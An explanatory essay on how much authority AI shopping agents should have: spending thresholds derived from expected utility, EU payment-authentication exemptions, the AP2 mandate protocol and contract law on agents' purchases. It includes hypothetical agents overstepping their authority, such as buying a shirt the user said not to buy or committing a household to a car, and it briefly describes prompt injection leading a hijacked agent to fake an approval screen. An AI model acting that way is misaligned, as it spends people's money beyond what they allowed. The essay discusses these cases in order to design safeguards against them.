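The European Law Institute would let silence count as consent. The consumer would get a phone notification that a contract was about to form and would have a short time to stop it. The institute prefers this to requiring approval because it better suits the purpose of automation. Its later model rules allow suppliers to use either method or to let consumers opt out entirely, according to the institute's *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II* (2025).

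A right to object would save the household from approving milk every few days. But if the phone is in a drawer at work, the purchase goes through, and the Institute's interim report would hold the household to it. The right therefore depends on someone noticing in time. Cancelling afterwards has the same weakness, but the time allowed for objecting is likely to be much shorter.

Supporters of the rule can keep it and still reduce the number of questions. The agent can put a week's groceries into one basket and ask once. A milk subscription may also be a single commitment, so one approval would cover many deliveries. Neither helps much with purchases that the household can't predict, such as a taxi or a replacement charger. If the household lets the agent buy those without asking because they are cheap, it has replaced the rule with a monetary threshold.

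## The case for asking above a limit

An agent with a monetary threshold buys milk, a taxi ride or a charger without asking, but asks before it buys a car. Many people already delegate this way. A manager may let staff order stationery without a signature but require one for a van, and parents who give a teenager lunch money don't expect a call before each purchase.

The hard part is choosing the amount. A household has no obvious way to pick between Walmart's announced settings of $50, $100 and $200, but it can estimate the right limit with a few assumptions.

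### When a question is worth its cost

The method dates from 1999, when Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* described LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that read a user's email and helped put meetings in the calendar. For each message, LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted this help. It then did nothing, asked the user or went ahead.

Horvitz chose between these options by expected utility, the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Going ahead is best if the user wants the action and usually worst if they don't. Asking is a small nuisance if they want it, but does much less damage than going ahead if they don't. This gives two thresholds for the probability that the user wants the action. The software should do nothing when the user probably doesn't want it, act when they almost certainly do, and ask in between.

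A buying agent is mostly concerned with the upper threshold, because the household has already given it an errand. Four quantities matter:

- *p* is the chance that the action is unwanted.
- *q* is the chance that the person would catch the mistake if asked.
- *L* is the remaining loss, or what the mistake still costs after the best available remedy.
- *c* is the cost of asking, including the interruption and any delay.

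If the agent acts alone, the household loses *p* × *L* on average. If the agent asks, the household pays *c* every time and still suffers the loss whenever it approves a mistake. That comes to *c* + *p* × (1 − *q*) × *L*. Asking is therefore cheaper when:

*p* × *L* > *c* + *p* × (1 − *q*) × *L*, or *p* × *q* × *L* > *c*

(Horvitz has no separate *q*. He gives asking one utility for when the user wants the action and another for when they don't, and *q* is part of the second.)

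To turn this into a price limit, let *r* be the share of the price that the household can recover after a mistake. The remaining loss is then the price multiplied by (1 − *r*), and the agent should ask when the price is above:

*c* / (*p* × *q* × (1 − *r*))

Suppose a question costs €0.50, which is a minute of someone's time at €30 an hour. The agent gets 3% of purchases wrong, and the person catches 60% of the mistakes they are asked about. If the household can recover none of the price, the limit is 0.50 / (0.03 × 0.60), or about €28. If it can recover 90%, the limit is about €278.

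These numbers are illustrative, and changing them can change the answer. In the table, the cost of asking stays at €0.50 and *q* at 60%, while the other two numbers vary.

| Share of purchases the agent gets wrong | Limit if nothing is recoverable | Limit if half is recoverable | Limit if 90% is recoverable |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1%** | €83 | €167 | €833 |
| **3%** | €28 | €56 | €278 |
| **10%** | €8 | €17 | €83 |

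The limit should rise as agents improve. A household that set a €28 limit for an agent with a 3% error rate would have to answer too many questions if the rate fell to 1%.

### Reversibility moves the limit

In this formula, the chance of getting money back raises the limit but doesn't replace it. With the original numbers, asking about a nonrefundable €5 bus ticket saves 9 cents on average and costs 50, but an agent that asks before every irreversible purchase would still ask.

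If an agent is buying €5,000 of furniture that the household can return for a 90% refund, asking first saves €9 on average, or 18 times the cost of the question. An agent that asks only before irreversible actions would not ask here if its designers had classed a 10% return fee as acceptable.

A supporter of the irreversible-only rule could reasonably reply that losing €5 is acceptable and losing €500 is not, but the rule then becomes a limit on the remaining loss. Both earlier rules are also limits, with extreme settings. Asking before every binding commitment sets the limit at zero for all commitments, while asking only before irreversible actions sets it at zero for those actions and at infinity for everything else.

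The household's errands are priced in dollars, but the arithmetic is the same if a question costs 50 cents. The $180 flight and the $2,400 sofa are far above the $28 limit, so the agent asks about both. The $600 room is refundable, so its recoverable share is the household's chance of spotting a bad booking before the cancellation deadline. The agent should ask unless that chance is above about 95%.

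This slightly overstates the case for asking. A user who would notice a wrong date in a question would probably also notice it in the booking email, so some of the mistakes caught by asking would have cost nothing anyway.

In principle, an agent could decide afresh for each purchase whether to ask. It is less likely to make a mistake buying the usual milk than a used car, and how disruptive a question is depends on what the person is doing. LookOut's developers timed users and found that those reading longer messages preferred to wait longer before getting help, so the program adjusted its delay to the length of the message.

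But an agent that calculates its own limit has to know how often it is wrong. If it estimates its error rate at 1% and the true rate is 10%, it will ask only above €83 when it should ask above €8. A fixed limit is cruder, but it doesn't depend on that estimate, and a wallet can enforce it by checking only the amount.

Horvitz accepted fixed thresholds for software like LookOut and let its users set them. He pointed out that anyone who sets a threshold is implicitly assuming some set of costs and benefits. With the figures above and no refunds, a household that sets a $50 limit is acting as though its agent gets one purchase in 60 wrong, or one in 240 if it sets the limit at $200.

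### How European payment law sets its limits

European banks already use limits of this kind. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) normally requires strong customer authentication before an online payment. The payer must prove their identity with at least two of three things: something they know, such as a password; something they have, such as a phone; and something they are, such as a fingerprint. The law firm Ashurst notes that the requirement also covers payments an AI agent initiates for someone, unless an exemption applies.

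Article 16 lets the payment provider skip this check for a remote payment of up to €30. (That this is so close to €28 is a coincidence.) The provider must also apply one of two running limits, which start again each time the payer authenticates:

- The payer's previous payments since the last check total no more than €100.
- The payer has made no more than five such payments in a row since the last check.

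The first limit counts only previous payments, so a payer who has already spent €100 could apparently make one more payment of €30 before the next check, for a total of €130.

Article 18 allows higher limits for providers with little fraud. A provider's fraud rate is the value of its fraudulent payments divided by the value of all its payments of that type over 90 days, and this rate determines how large a payment it may exempt. The last column below multiplies the limit by the fraud rate.

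| Largest exempt payment | Highest permitted fraud rate for cards | Limit × fraud rate |
|---|---|---|
| **€100** | 0.13% | €0.13 |
| **€250** | 0.06% | €0.15 |
| **€500** | 0.01% | €0.05 |

If providers set limits by the formula above and everything else stayed the same, halving the chance of a problem would double the limit, and the last column would be constant. The first two rows come close to that. The third is much stricter, because a provider has to cut its fraud rate to a sixth to raise its limit from €250 to €500.

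Besides keeping to the limit on the amount, the provider must check each payment for warning signs, such as abnormal spending or an unusual location. If its fraud rate is too high for two consecutive quarters, it loses the exemption for that range of payments until the rate has been low enough for a quarter.

An agent's developer could borrow this system but would need to replace the fraud figures, which cover unauthorized payments and would miss an agent buying a shirt in the wrong size. The developer could instead track the share of the agent's spending that users cancel, return or complain about, then raise the limit when that share falls and lower it when it rises. This would be a rough measure, because people also return things they chose themselves and keep some bad purchases to avoid the trouble of returning them.

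The exemptions are also only permissions. A bank may still authenticate a €10 payment, and an agent may still ask about one.

The amounts may change, though probably not soon. On 29 October 2026, the Council of the EU adopted its position on a new Payment Services Regulation, which still needs the European Parliament's approval (The Legal 500, *EU PSD3/PSR*, 2026). The European Banking Authority will have a year after the law enters into force to submit new technical standards, including on these exemptions (Vixio, *Revised EU Payments Regulation Package Moves Closer With Release of Draft Texts*). A speaker quoted in The Paypers' *What PSD3 and PSR change for fraud prevention* (2026) expected the new rules to apply 21 months after ratification.

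### Company cards and agents' wallets

Companies have long used approval limits for staff, and some now give agents their own cards. In August 2026, the financial technology company Mercury launched Agent Cards, which give an agent its own payment credential instead of an employee's, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Just Got Their Own Company Credit Cards* (2026). A separate card makes it easier to set a lower limit for the agent than for the employee and to see what the agent bought. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Put Corporate Card Spending Rules to the Test* (2026) describes cards from other companies for a single transaction or a recurring budget.

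Spending limits for consumers are often planned but not yet available. Users of Link, Stripe's digital wallet, have to approve each of an agent's spending requests, but Stripe (2026) plans to let them set spending limits and decide when the agent can go ahead alone. Another Stripe product, Stripe Projects, already has a default cap of $100 a month for each provider, according to sysdesign-wiki's *Stripe — Giving agents the ability to pay* (2026).

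A spending cap is different from a threshold above which the agent must ask. A press release from the Canadian wallet company Snaplii, *As Muse Tops the App Store and Instinct Raises $1 Billion* (2026), advertises a separate balance for agents. The user loads some money and sets a limit, such as $50, and the agent can spend only what is there. This limits the possible loss, but the agent could still waste the whole $50 without asking. It also couldn't buy a $60 coat that the household would gladly have approved. A household might sensibly want the agent to ask above one amount and be blocked from spending more than a higher one.

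Consumers seem to like the idea of a limit, but there is little evidence about where they would set it. Forkast cites an April 2026 Product.ai survey in which 42% of respondents would not trust an AI with purchases above some unspecified amount. Only 14% trusted AI to make purchases without manual verification.

### Many small purchases and split orders

An agent with a €28 limit could make 40 purchases of €25 in a month and spend €1,000 without asking once. If the mistakes are unrelated, the agent is right not to ask, because with the original numbers and no refunds, 40 questions would cost €20 and save only €18.

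But mistakes are often related. If the agent has misunderstood which cat food the cat will eat, it will probably buy the wrong one every week. At €9 a week for ten weeks, the misunderstanding costs €90, so a question about the first bag would have been worthwhile. A software fault can be worse. An agent stuck in a loop, placing the same €20 order every minute, would spend €1,200 in an hour without any single order reaching the limit.

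The usual fix is a cumulative budget. The agent adds up what it has spent since the household last approved anything, and asks before the total exceeds a limit such as €100. The request can list recent purchases so the household can notice a repeated mistake, such as ten bags of the wrong cat food.

This needn't bring back all the questions the limit was meant to remove. The household with four $12 grocery orders a week spends about $2,500 a year on them. With a $100 budget, it would get about 25 questions a year instead of 208, though each would cover several orders and take longer to read.

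A budget can also run over a fixed period. Stablecoin Insider describes agent wallets that hold USDC, a digital currency tied to the dollar, and have caps per transaction, day, week and month. Each cap must be at least as high as the one before it, so the software rejects a $100 cap per transaction alongside a $50 daily cap. The periods are rolling, so the daily cap applies to spending over the previous 24 hours. With calendar days, an agent could spend the whole daily budget just before midnight and again just after.

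A limit on each payment can also miss split orders. Say the household has a $200 limit and wants six dining chairs at $90 each. If the agent buys two chairs from each of three shops, it makes three payments of $180 and spends $540 without asking. Employees sometimes split invoices on purpose to avoid their manager's approval. The agent may split the order only because no shop has six chairs in stock, but if the chairs are too low for the table, the household still has six unsuitable chairs.

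The limit should therefore apply to the whole errand. EU payment law has a similar rule for batches. When a payer approves several remote payments together, Article 5 of the European Commission's regulation requires the authentication code to be specific to their total amount and to the payees.

It also matters whose spending counts toward a limit. In the European Banking Authority's *Application of the Low Value Transaction Limits*, a bank asked whether the Article 16 limits apply to an account as a whole or separately to each person authorised to use it, and whether all of a person's cards should be counted together. Similarly, if a household had two agents and three cards, and each combination had its own €100 budget, the agents could spend €600 between them. Stripe Projects' cap has a similar gap, because an agent that used ten providers could spend $1,000 a month. A total is reliable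 only if whoever keeps it can see all the payments, so a wallet or a bank is better placed to keep it than a single shop.

### Subscriptions and commitments with no price

A €12 monthly subscription is below a €28 limit, but it costs €144 a year. If the household would take eight months to notice an unwanted one, the mistake would cost €96. The agent should compare the limit with that €96, or with the price of the minimum term if that is higher.

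For a monthly payment, an agent could ask at the start and again when the price changes, and it doesn't need to ask in between. Article 14 of the same EU regulation takes a similar approach. The payer must authenticate when they set up or change a series of payments of the same amount to the same payee, but the provider can exempt the payments that follow. Asking again when the price changes would help with introductory offers, where the first payment is a poor guide to later ones.

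Deposits cause a similar problem. If the sofa maker takes $50 now and $2,350 on delivery, an agent that looks only at today's payment will commit the household to a $2,400 sofa without asking. A hotel that charges on arrival may take nothing when the agent books. The agent should count everything the household would owe, including amounts it has offered in a message but not yet paid.

Some mistakes involve no payment. If the agent tells the car's seller that the household would pay $8,500, it spends nothing, so a spending limit never applies. The original formula still works because it uses the loss, not the price. If the seller would otherwise have settled for $8,000, the disclosure costs $500. With the same error rates, asking first would save $9 on average.

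Even when there is a price, it can be a poor measure of the loss. A €15 train ticket for the wrong morning could make someone miss a €300 flight. An agent that had booked both could count the flight as part of the loss, but it might have no information about the job interview the passenger was travelling to.

The practical fix is a short list of actions that always need approval, whatever they cost. It might include revealing a budget, cancelling an existing booking, sharing medical details and accepting a contract with a minimum term. The list is easier to use than an estimate of what each disclosure would cost, but it will miss cases its author didn't think of. It also means the household's rule is no longer purely monetary.

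### The same limit for everyone

A $200 mistake is an irritation to one household and the electricity bill to another. Most products quote the same amounts to both.

The formula allows for some of this difference. With the other figures unchanged, someone who values their time at €120 an hour loses €2 by answering a one-minute question, so their limit is €111. Someone who values it at €9 an hour loses 15 cents, so their limit is about €8. The loss from a bad purchase may differ too. If the purchase empties an account a week before payday, the household may also have to pay overdraft charges or a late fee on the rent, which makes the remaining loss greater than the purchase price.

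One way to fix this is to base the limit on what a person normally spends. EU payment providers that use the Article 18 exemption must consider the payer's previous spending patterns, and an agent could likewise ask about any purchase that is unusually large for the household. But past spending may not reflect what a household can afford now, because a family that has just lost a salary may still have last year's spending pattern. A limit set as a share of the account balance would adjust faster, if the household was willing to show the agent that balance.

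LookOut let users enter how good or bad they considered each outcome, then calculated the thresholds. Few people would want to do this before an everyday purchase. A household could more easily name the largest loss it would not mind, and the wallet could adjust the limit for each purchase according to how much of the price was recoverable.

Even a well-chosen spending limit covers only the amount. *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, 2026) gives the example of someone who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys one anyway. The price is within the limit, but the user plainly didn't want the purchase, so the agent should have put the probability that they wanted it below Horvitz's lower threshold and done nothing. PYMNTS makes the same point about company agents, which can stay within a card's limit and still exceed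 their authority to buy.

Some developers plan to combine the amount with other conditions. For example, OpenAI plans for ChatGPT Wallet to have both spending limits and users' own rules for specific products, according to Financial Express' *What is ChatGPT Wallet, and how to set it up*. A signed mandate can also combine conditions.

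## The case for authorising in advance and correcting afterwards

Suppose an airline cuts the fare to the wedding from €300 to €240 at three in the morning, and the cheap seats are gone by breakfast. An agent authorised the evening before can buy the ticket in time, while one that has to ask first will miss the fare because the user's phone is on silent.

In the formula for spending limits, the cost of asking includes any delay. If a non-refundable ticket costs €240 now and there is an even chance that the household will answer too late and have to pay €300, asking costs €30 on average, plus the interruption. With the earlier error rates, asking saves an average of only 3% × 60% × €240, or €4.32, so the household does better if the agent buys the ticket without asking.

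A program also compares the price with the limit in the same way every time, however many purchases it handles. But it can only check a purchase against wishes that somebody has written down in a form it can test.

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is an attempt to provide that form. Google proposed it with PayPal and other companies in September 2025 (Mehrotra, *Agent Payments Protocol*, 2025). Version 0.2 followed in April 2026. Google's *We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* promotes it as a way for agents to pay while the buyer is away, for example by buying limited-run tickets the moment they go on sale.

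### When the buyer is there to sign

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* splits the buyer's authorisation into two signed records. The Checkout Mandate covers what the agent may buy, and the merchant checks it. The Payment Mandate covers the payment, and the credential provider checks it. A credential provider is a digital wallet or similar service that supplies the means of payment.

With the buyer present, a purchase in AP2's *Flow Examples* goes roughly like this:

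1. The agent fills a basket, and the merchant signs a record of it.
2. The agent sends the details to a Trusted Surface, a screen that shows them to the buyer.
3. The buyer approves, perhaps with a fingerprint, and the Trusted Surface signs both mandates.
4. The credential provider checks the Payment Mandate and issues a payment token.
5. The agent gives the merchant the token and the Checkout Mandate. The merchant checks that the basket is still the same and takes payment.
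6. The merchant and its payment processor return signed receipts.

Both mandates contain a digital fingerprint of the merchant's signed basket, so nobody can use the approval of one basket to pay for another. The buyer confirms the purchase as usual, but with better records.

The Trusted Surface is there because the protocol treats the agent as untrusted. AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that developers cannot prevent prompt injection, in which text an agent reads, such as a product description, contains instructions that hijack it. If a hijacked agent drew its own approval screen, it could display €240 and collect a signature for €2,400.

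The Trusted Surface must therefore be "non-agentic", meaning it runs on predictable code and passes no work to a language model. AP2's *Implementation Considerations* suggests a fixed part of the shopping app, a separate wallet, the card issuer's app, a browser or the phone's own software.

This only ensures that buyers see what they are signing. The agent still writes the contents, so if it has misunderstood the date, the Trusted Surface will display the wrong one.

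### When the buyer is away

Under AP2, a buyer who won't be there for the purchase signs "open" mandates, which contain constraints instead of a final basket. The agent must first repeat back what it thinks it should buy, and the buyer must confirm this and agree to a purchase in their absence.

When the agent finds something suitable, it signs "closed" mandates for that basket and payment, and sends them with the open ones. The merchant checks the basket against the buyer's constraints, and the credential provider checks the payment against them. Either must refuse if a constraint fails.

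An open mandate is a little like a signed cheque with the amount left blank, so AP2 restricts how an agent can use it:

- **The agent's key.** The mandate names a cryptographic key that belongs to the agent. A thief who copied the mandate could not use it without that key.
- **An expiry time.** AP2 recommends the shortest period in which the agent can finish the task. A sample mandate for a $199 pair of trainers lasts one hour.
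- **A bar on reuse.** Once the agent has presented an open mandate, it must not present it again unless it receives a signed rejection. Otherwise, it could use one mandate to buy the same trip from three airlines. A buyer can allow repeat payments, but has to say so in the mandate and can set their frequency, number and total.

The expiry time is a compromise. A mandate that lasts an hour is no use for a fare that may fall next week, but one that lasts a month leaves plenty of time for the household's plans to change.

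The ban on reuse relies partly on the agent following an instruction, even though the protocol treats that agent as a potential attacker. Credential providers and card networks may reject overlapping mandates, but AP2 does not require them to. A developer can remove much of this weakness by having fixed code check each mandate before the agent's key signs it.

One company may also play several of these roles. If the agent's developer runs both the Trusted Surface and the wallet, it is checking its own agent's payments, and the merchant may be the only independent check left.

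### A flight under €300

Say the household wants one return ticket, out on Friday 11 June and back on Sunday 13 June, for less than €300. It is happy with either of two airlines and wants the agent to stop looking on Sunday night. The open mandates could contain these limits:

| Limit | What it stops | What it lets through |
|---|---|---|
| **A total of at most €299.99** | A €310 fare | A €299 fare that cost €150 last week |
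| **One item from a list of acceptable tickets** | Any other ticket, a second seat, or insurance that the airline lists as a separate item | A ticket that the agent put on the list by mistake |
| **Two approved airlines** | A purchase from an unknown seller | A fare with poor terms from an approved one |
| **Expiry on Sunday night** | A purchase on Monday | A purchase on Saturday, after the wedding moves on Friday |

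(Developers will have to be careful with the first limit. AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines the maximum as a whole number of cents, but one of its examples gives it as 100.50.)

AP2 has no constraint for travel dates. The Payment Mandate's "execution date" constraint controls when the payment happens. To fix the dates of the trip, the agent has to list the ID of every acceptable ticket, in the format set out in AP2's *Checkout Mandate*. That works only if the airline gives each dated trip its own ID and the agent can find those IDs before the household signs.

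The list does catch some mistakes that a spending limit would miss. The basket has to match the listed quantities exactly, in a single checkout, so an agent with a mandate for six dining chairs could not buy two from each of three shops.

The price limit also stays fairly private. It is part of the Payment Mandate, which goes to the credential provider and the payment processor, so the airline doesn't have to learn that the household would pay €299. An airline that processes its own payments might still find out.

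Vaguer requests are harder to express as constraints. One of AP2's examples of buying in the user's absence is a request for two concert tickets close to the main stage for no more than $1,000. The price limit is easy to express, but version 0.2 has no constraint for distance to a stage. The agent would have to list acceptable seats by ID, possibly before the tickets go on sale. If the request is not for a specific product, the merchant can require the user to come back and confirm. American Express, which plans to cover some agent errors, warns that it may reject claims over subjective instructions such as "best", according to ABC Money's *Amex sets out how AI shopping agents should prove what customers asked* (2026).

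The last row of the table shows the most serious problem for advance authorisation. If the wedding moves and nobody remembers the mandate, the agent can buy a useless ticket that satisfies every constraint. Asking the user at the time of purchase would probably catch this. AP2 recommends that agents give users a way to manage active mandates, but the household still has to remember to use it.

An individual draft submitted to the IETF, an internet standards body, addresses a similar problem in financial transactions by proposing constraints that depend on outside facts at the time the agent acts, such as whether a trading venue is open. A flight mandate could in principle depend on the wedding still being in the household's calendar, but this would only work if somebody kept the calendar up to date.

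### Can a mandate require a refundable fare?

Version 0.2 has no constraint for this. The merchant's basket in the trainers example includes the words "30-day returns", but none of the defined constraints checks them. Version 0.1 of AP2 came closer. In one of its samples, a buyer asks for "some cool red shoes in my size", and the mandate has a "required_refundability" field set to true.

Developers can add a refund constraint themselves if they give it a unique name, define its fields and specify how to test it. A yes-or-no field would be too crude for air fares, because an airline might answer yes even if it offers only a voucher or keeps a large fee. A better constraint would require a refund of at least 95% of the price, to the original card, for cancellations up to a week before departure. Airlines would then have to publish their terms in a form that software could check against the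 constraint.

Many merchants would not recognise a new constraint at first. AP2's *Agent Authorization* requires them to treat any constraint they don't recognise as failed. They can then return an error that sends the agent back to the buyer for direct approval. The household would have to answer an unnecessary question, but the agent would not buy a ticket nobody wanted.

With such a constraint, the household could combine advance authorisation with the irreversible-only rule. The agent would buy refundable fares overnight but ask before buying non-refundable ones, so it would miss some bargains at three in the morning.

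### Acting first and checking afterwards

In 2024, Shishir Patil and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley proposed GoEX, a software counterpart to advance authorisation that runs actions chosen by a language model. They argued that people often find it much easier to judge an action after seeing its result than to check it beforehand. GoEX therefore relied on a way to undo actions and on limits to the damage they could do.

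Parallax's snapshots and STRATUS's Undo Agent are later examples of the first protection.

The argument holds for some purchases. A household may skim over a list of ticket IDs but notice at once that its booking email says 05:50. If the ticket is non-refundable, only the mandate still protects the household, by having kept the price below €300.

A program could also do the checking. At any hour, it could compare a booking confirmation with the household's calendar a minute after the purchase and cancel the booking if the dates don't match. This would leave more of the cancellation period for correcting mistakes. But the check should start from the original request, because if it relied on the agent's summary, it would repeat any misunderstanding in it.

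AP2 limits what an agent can buy and produces receipts that somebody can check, but it has no procedure for reversing a purchase.

### A signed record is evidence

After a mistake, AP2 provides proof of what happened. Someone investigating a dispute can verify the signatures, recompute the basket's fingerprint and check that the receipts match the mandates. AP2 does not cover the rest of the dispute process, including how long to keep the records and how to retrieve them.

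Mastercard and Google have developed a related record called Verifiable Intent. Fourez (2026) writes in *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* that it links the cardholder's identity, their instructions and the resulting purchase in a form that is hard to tamper with. In the technical description of *Verifiable Intent*, a credential valid for about a year first ties the user to a key on their device. The user then signs either the final purchase or, if they plan to be away, a set of constraints. Fourez adds that merchants can use the record to decide whether an autonomous purchase needs further confirmation.

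Google and Mastercard have given both designs to the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys. Its chief technology officer, Kaushik, describes AP2 as standardising how people define and communicate consent, and Verifiable Intent as standardising how others verify it. The FIDO Alliance (2026) is developing specifications from the two designs in a working group chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa. EMVCo, which manages technical specifications for card payments, also has a draft framework that would let the companies involved in a payment see what the consumer had authorised, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026).

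Shared records should make disputes easier to settle, but they won't always help the buyer. If the checks fail and the agent pays €340 on a €300 mandate, the record supports the household, but it supports the airline if the household signed a list with the wrong Friday. Mehrotra expects mandates to give merchants stronger evidence for contesting chargebacks, the card-payment reversals that follow a cardholder's dispute.

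AP2 does not change the card rules and laws that determine who pays for a mistake the buyer authorised. The household can prove exactly what it signed, but it will get its €240 back only if the fare is refundable, it has a right to cancel, or the airline chooses to refund it.

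## When an agent's act binds its principal

A signed mandate shows what the household allowed its agent to do. Under contract law, whether the household then owes a seller anything depends on whether there was an offer and an acceptance. An agent that is supposed to ask before every binding commitment therefore has to ask before an offer is accepted.

### From the listing to the dispatch email

A web page that shows a sofa and its price looks like an offer to sell the sofa. In English and US law, and in many other systems, it is usually only an invitation to make an offer. Otherwise a shop with one sofa left would owe a sofa to everybody who clicked "buy". The buyer makes the offer by ordering, and the shop accepts or declines it. (An advert can be an offer if it is definite enough, for example if it promises a particular coat for $10 to the first person through the door.)

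The shop's terms largely determine when it accepts an order. A hotel site that replies "your booking is confirmed" has accepted within seconds. Other shops send an email that only acknowledges the order, and their terms say they accept it when they dispatch the goods. Patel (2026), in *Contracting By Agent*, notes that the agent's platform may treat a purchase as complete once the agent places the order, even if the merchant later rejects it.

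An agent that mistakes the acknowledgment email for an acceptance can commit its principal too early. Suppose it requests the hotel room, receives "we have received your request" and buys the $180 flight. If the hotel then declines, the household has a ticket and nowhere to stay. The agent took the steps in the right order, but it should have waited for the hotel's acceptance before buying the flight.

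There is no contract until the shop accepts the order, and under English and US law the household can normally withdraw the order before then. But the shop's software may accept at once, and German law generally holds buyers to an order until the shop could be expected to have replied. The agent should therefore ask before it orders, even if the shop's terms delay acceptance until dispatch.

### A price agreed by message

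The car sale has no checkout and perhaps no written terms. A court would ask what a reasonable person in the seller's position would have understood from the messages, whatever the household privately intended. If the seller writes "I'd take $8,200" and the agent replies "agreed, we'll collect it on Saturday", most people would see a deal, so a wallet's request for approval on Saturday would come too late to prevent it.

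If the household breaks the contract, it may owe less than the full $8,200. Under US sales law, a seller who resells the car properly can usually claim the difference between the contract price and the resale price, plus reasonable expenses. If the next buyer pays $7,700, the household owes at least $500 and has no car.

The agent can avoid this by writing "$8,200 works for us, subject to the owner's approval". A reasonable seller will know that there is no deal yet, so the agent can haggle alone and leave the commitment to the household. But the seller hasn't committed either, and may sell the car to somebody else in the meantime.

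If the agent makes an offer without such a condition, a household in a common-law country can withdraw it at any time before the seller accepts, even if the agent promised to keep it open until Friday, unless the seller gave something in return for that promise. US law makes an exception for merchants, who can't withdraw an offer to buy or sell goods if they promised in a signed record to hold it open. The exception lasts for three months at most. It wouldn't apply to the household, but it could apply to a car dealer whose purchasing agent writes "this price is good until the 30th". Under German law, by contrast, an offer binds its maker unless they have said otherwise.

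A household can withdraw an offer, but the withdrawal normally takes effect only when it reaches the seller, and a seller who also uses an agent may accept before anyone can send it. An agent that asks only before irreversible actions might treat the offer as reversible and send it without asking. It might send offers for three cars at once, planning to withdraw two when the first seller replies. If all three sellers accept within a minute, the household has bought three cars.

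### US statutes on contracts made by software

The main US statute is the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA), a 1999 model law from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to the law firm Proskauer. UETA defines an electronic agent as a program that someone uses to start an action or respond to one without an individual's review. The drafters had much simpler software in mind, but Proskauer says today's AI agents arguably fit the definition.

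In the version of Section 14 on the Massachusetts Legislature's *Automated transactions; contracts* page, two electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions". An electronic agent can also form one with a person. So if the car's seller had an agent too, the two agents could agree to the sale overnight. Section 14 leaves the terms of the contract to other law, and it doesn't turn a vague exchange into an offer and an acceptance.

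Under Section 9, an electronic record or signature is attributable to a person if it was that person's act. The other side may prove this in any way, including by showing that a security procedure worked. Under the official comments, the acts of a person's electronic agent count as the person's own. The seller would still have to show that the message came from the household's agent and not from a stranger using its name. AP2's signatures would be good evidence of that.

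According to another comment that Proskauer quotes, the person who employs a tool is generally responsible for its results because the tool has "no independent volition of its own". Kern writes in *From Code to Consent* that German legal opinion mostly reaches the same result. On this view, a buyer who puts an AI system to work shows a general intention to contract, which covers what the system then does.

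The federal E-SIGN Act has a matching rule for interstate and foreign commerce. Nobody may deny a contract legal effect solely because an electronic agent helped form it, "so long as" the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". This helps in New York, whose statute doesn't mention electronic agents. But E-SIGN doesn't explain when an action is attributable, so a court would have to look elsewhere, perhaps to UETA.

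These statutes also make it hard to dismiss the car deal as only a chat. In most US states, a court will generally enforce a sale of goods for $500 or more only against someone who signed a written record of it. Under UETA, an electronic record can count as writing, and a typed name as a signature if the sender meant it as one. The agent's messages might therefore meet this requirement for the car. The sofa sale may not need a signed record, because the rule exempts goods made specially for a buyer once the maker has made a substantial start. English law doesn't require writing for either purchase.

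The rules are stricter for some international sales. Kern lists six countries, including Argentina, Chile and Vietnam, that have kept a writing requirement under the UN convention on sales between businesses. Kern concludes that an AI system cannot make a binding declaration in those sales.

### Whether the household can avoid its own agent's mistake

UETA also covers errors, in section 10. The Future of Privacy Forum reads it generously, as allowing individuals to avoid a transaction that an agent entered into if they had no opportunity to prevent or correct an error. If that reading is right, a household whose agent booked the wrong weekend without asking could often avoid the booking.

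The wording of section 10 doesn't really support this. It gives an individual a way out only under these conditions:

- The individual made an error in dealing with another person's electronic agent, such as a shop's checkout.
- That electronic agent gave them no opportunity to prevent or correct the error.
- On learning of the error, they promptly told the other person about it and said that they had not meant to be bound.
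- They took reasonable steps to return anything they had received, and had not used it or benefited from it.

The rule suits a person who types 11 rooms instead of 1 and never sees a review page. It fits less well when the household's agent types 11, because no individual made the error or was dealing with the hotel's software.

The household's lawyer could reasonably argue that if section 9 treats the agent's acts as the household's own when the hotel wants its money, the agent's errors should be treated the same way. But making the household answerable for a message doesn't make the agent an individual, and section 14 has separate rules for individuals and electronic agents. The argument would also rarely win the case, because most checkouts show a summary before the final click, so the hotel did give the agent an opportunity to correct the error.

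The lawyer could also argue that the agent belongs to its developer, so a user who mistypes a date to ChatGPT has made an error in dealing with OpenAI's electronic agent. At best, this would undo the user's instruction to OpenAI but not the booking, because the hotel received exactly the order the agent sent.

UETA's official comments discuss a closer case, in which a buyer orders 100 widgets but the buyer's own system changes the order to 1,000, which the comments call a "change". If the two sides had agreed on a security procedure that would have caught the change, and only one side followed it, that side can avoid the changed order. Otherwise, section 10 leaves the matter to other law, including the law of mistake. Few households will have agreed on such a procedure with a hotel, so that other law will usually decide their cases.

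| What went wrong | Can the household use section 10's rule for individuals? |
|---|---|
| **Someone in the household types 11 rooms on a hotel's site, which has no review step** | Yes, if they act promptly and meet the other conditions |
| **The same person makes the same error on a site with a review page** | No |
| **The agent enters 11 rooms after an instruction to book 1** | Probably not |
| **Someone tells the agent 11 by mistake, and it books 11** | Probably not against the hotel |

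A court could still extend the rule to agents. Until one does, a developer who leaves out the confirmation step, assuming the user can always legally undo a mistaken order, is taking a considerable risk with the user's money.

### International rules on automated contracts

UNCITRAL, the UN's trade law commission, prepared the Electronic Communications Convention of 2005, which Kern reports that 20 countries have ratified. It covers international contracts between businesses and excludes purchases for personal or household use, so it matters more to a company's purchasing agent than to the household's. Three of its articles cover the same ground as the national rules:

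- **Article 11** treats a proposal that is open to everyone online, such as a web shop's listing, as an invitation to make offers, unless it clearly shows an intention to be bound.
- **Article 12** protects contracts that an automated system makes with a person or with another automated system. Nobody can challenge one solely because no person reviewed each step.
- **Article 14** lets a person who makes an input error in dealing with another party's automated system withdraw the mistaken part of the message, if the system gave no opportunity to correct it. The person must give notice as soon as possible and must not have gained any material benefit.

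Like section 10, Article 14 covers errors made by people but not errors made by a buyer's software.

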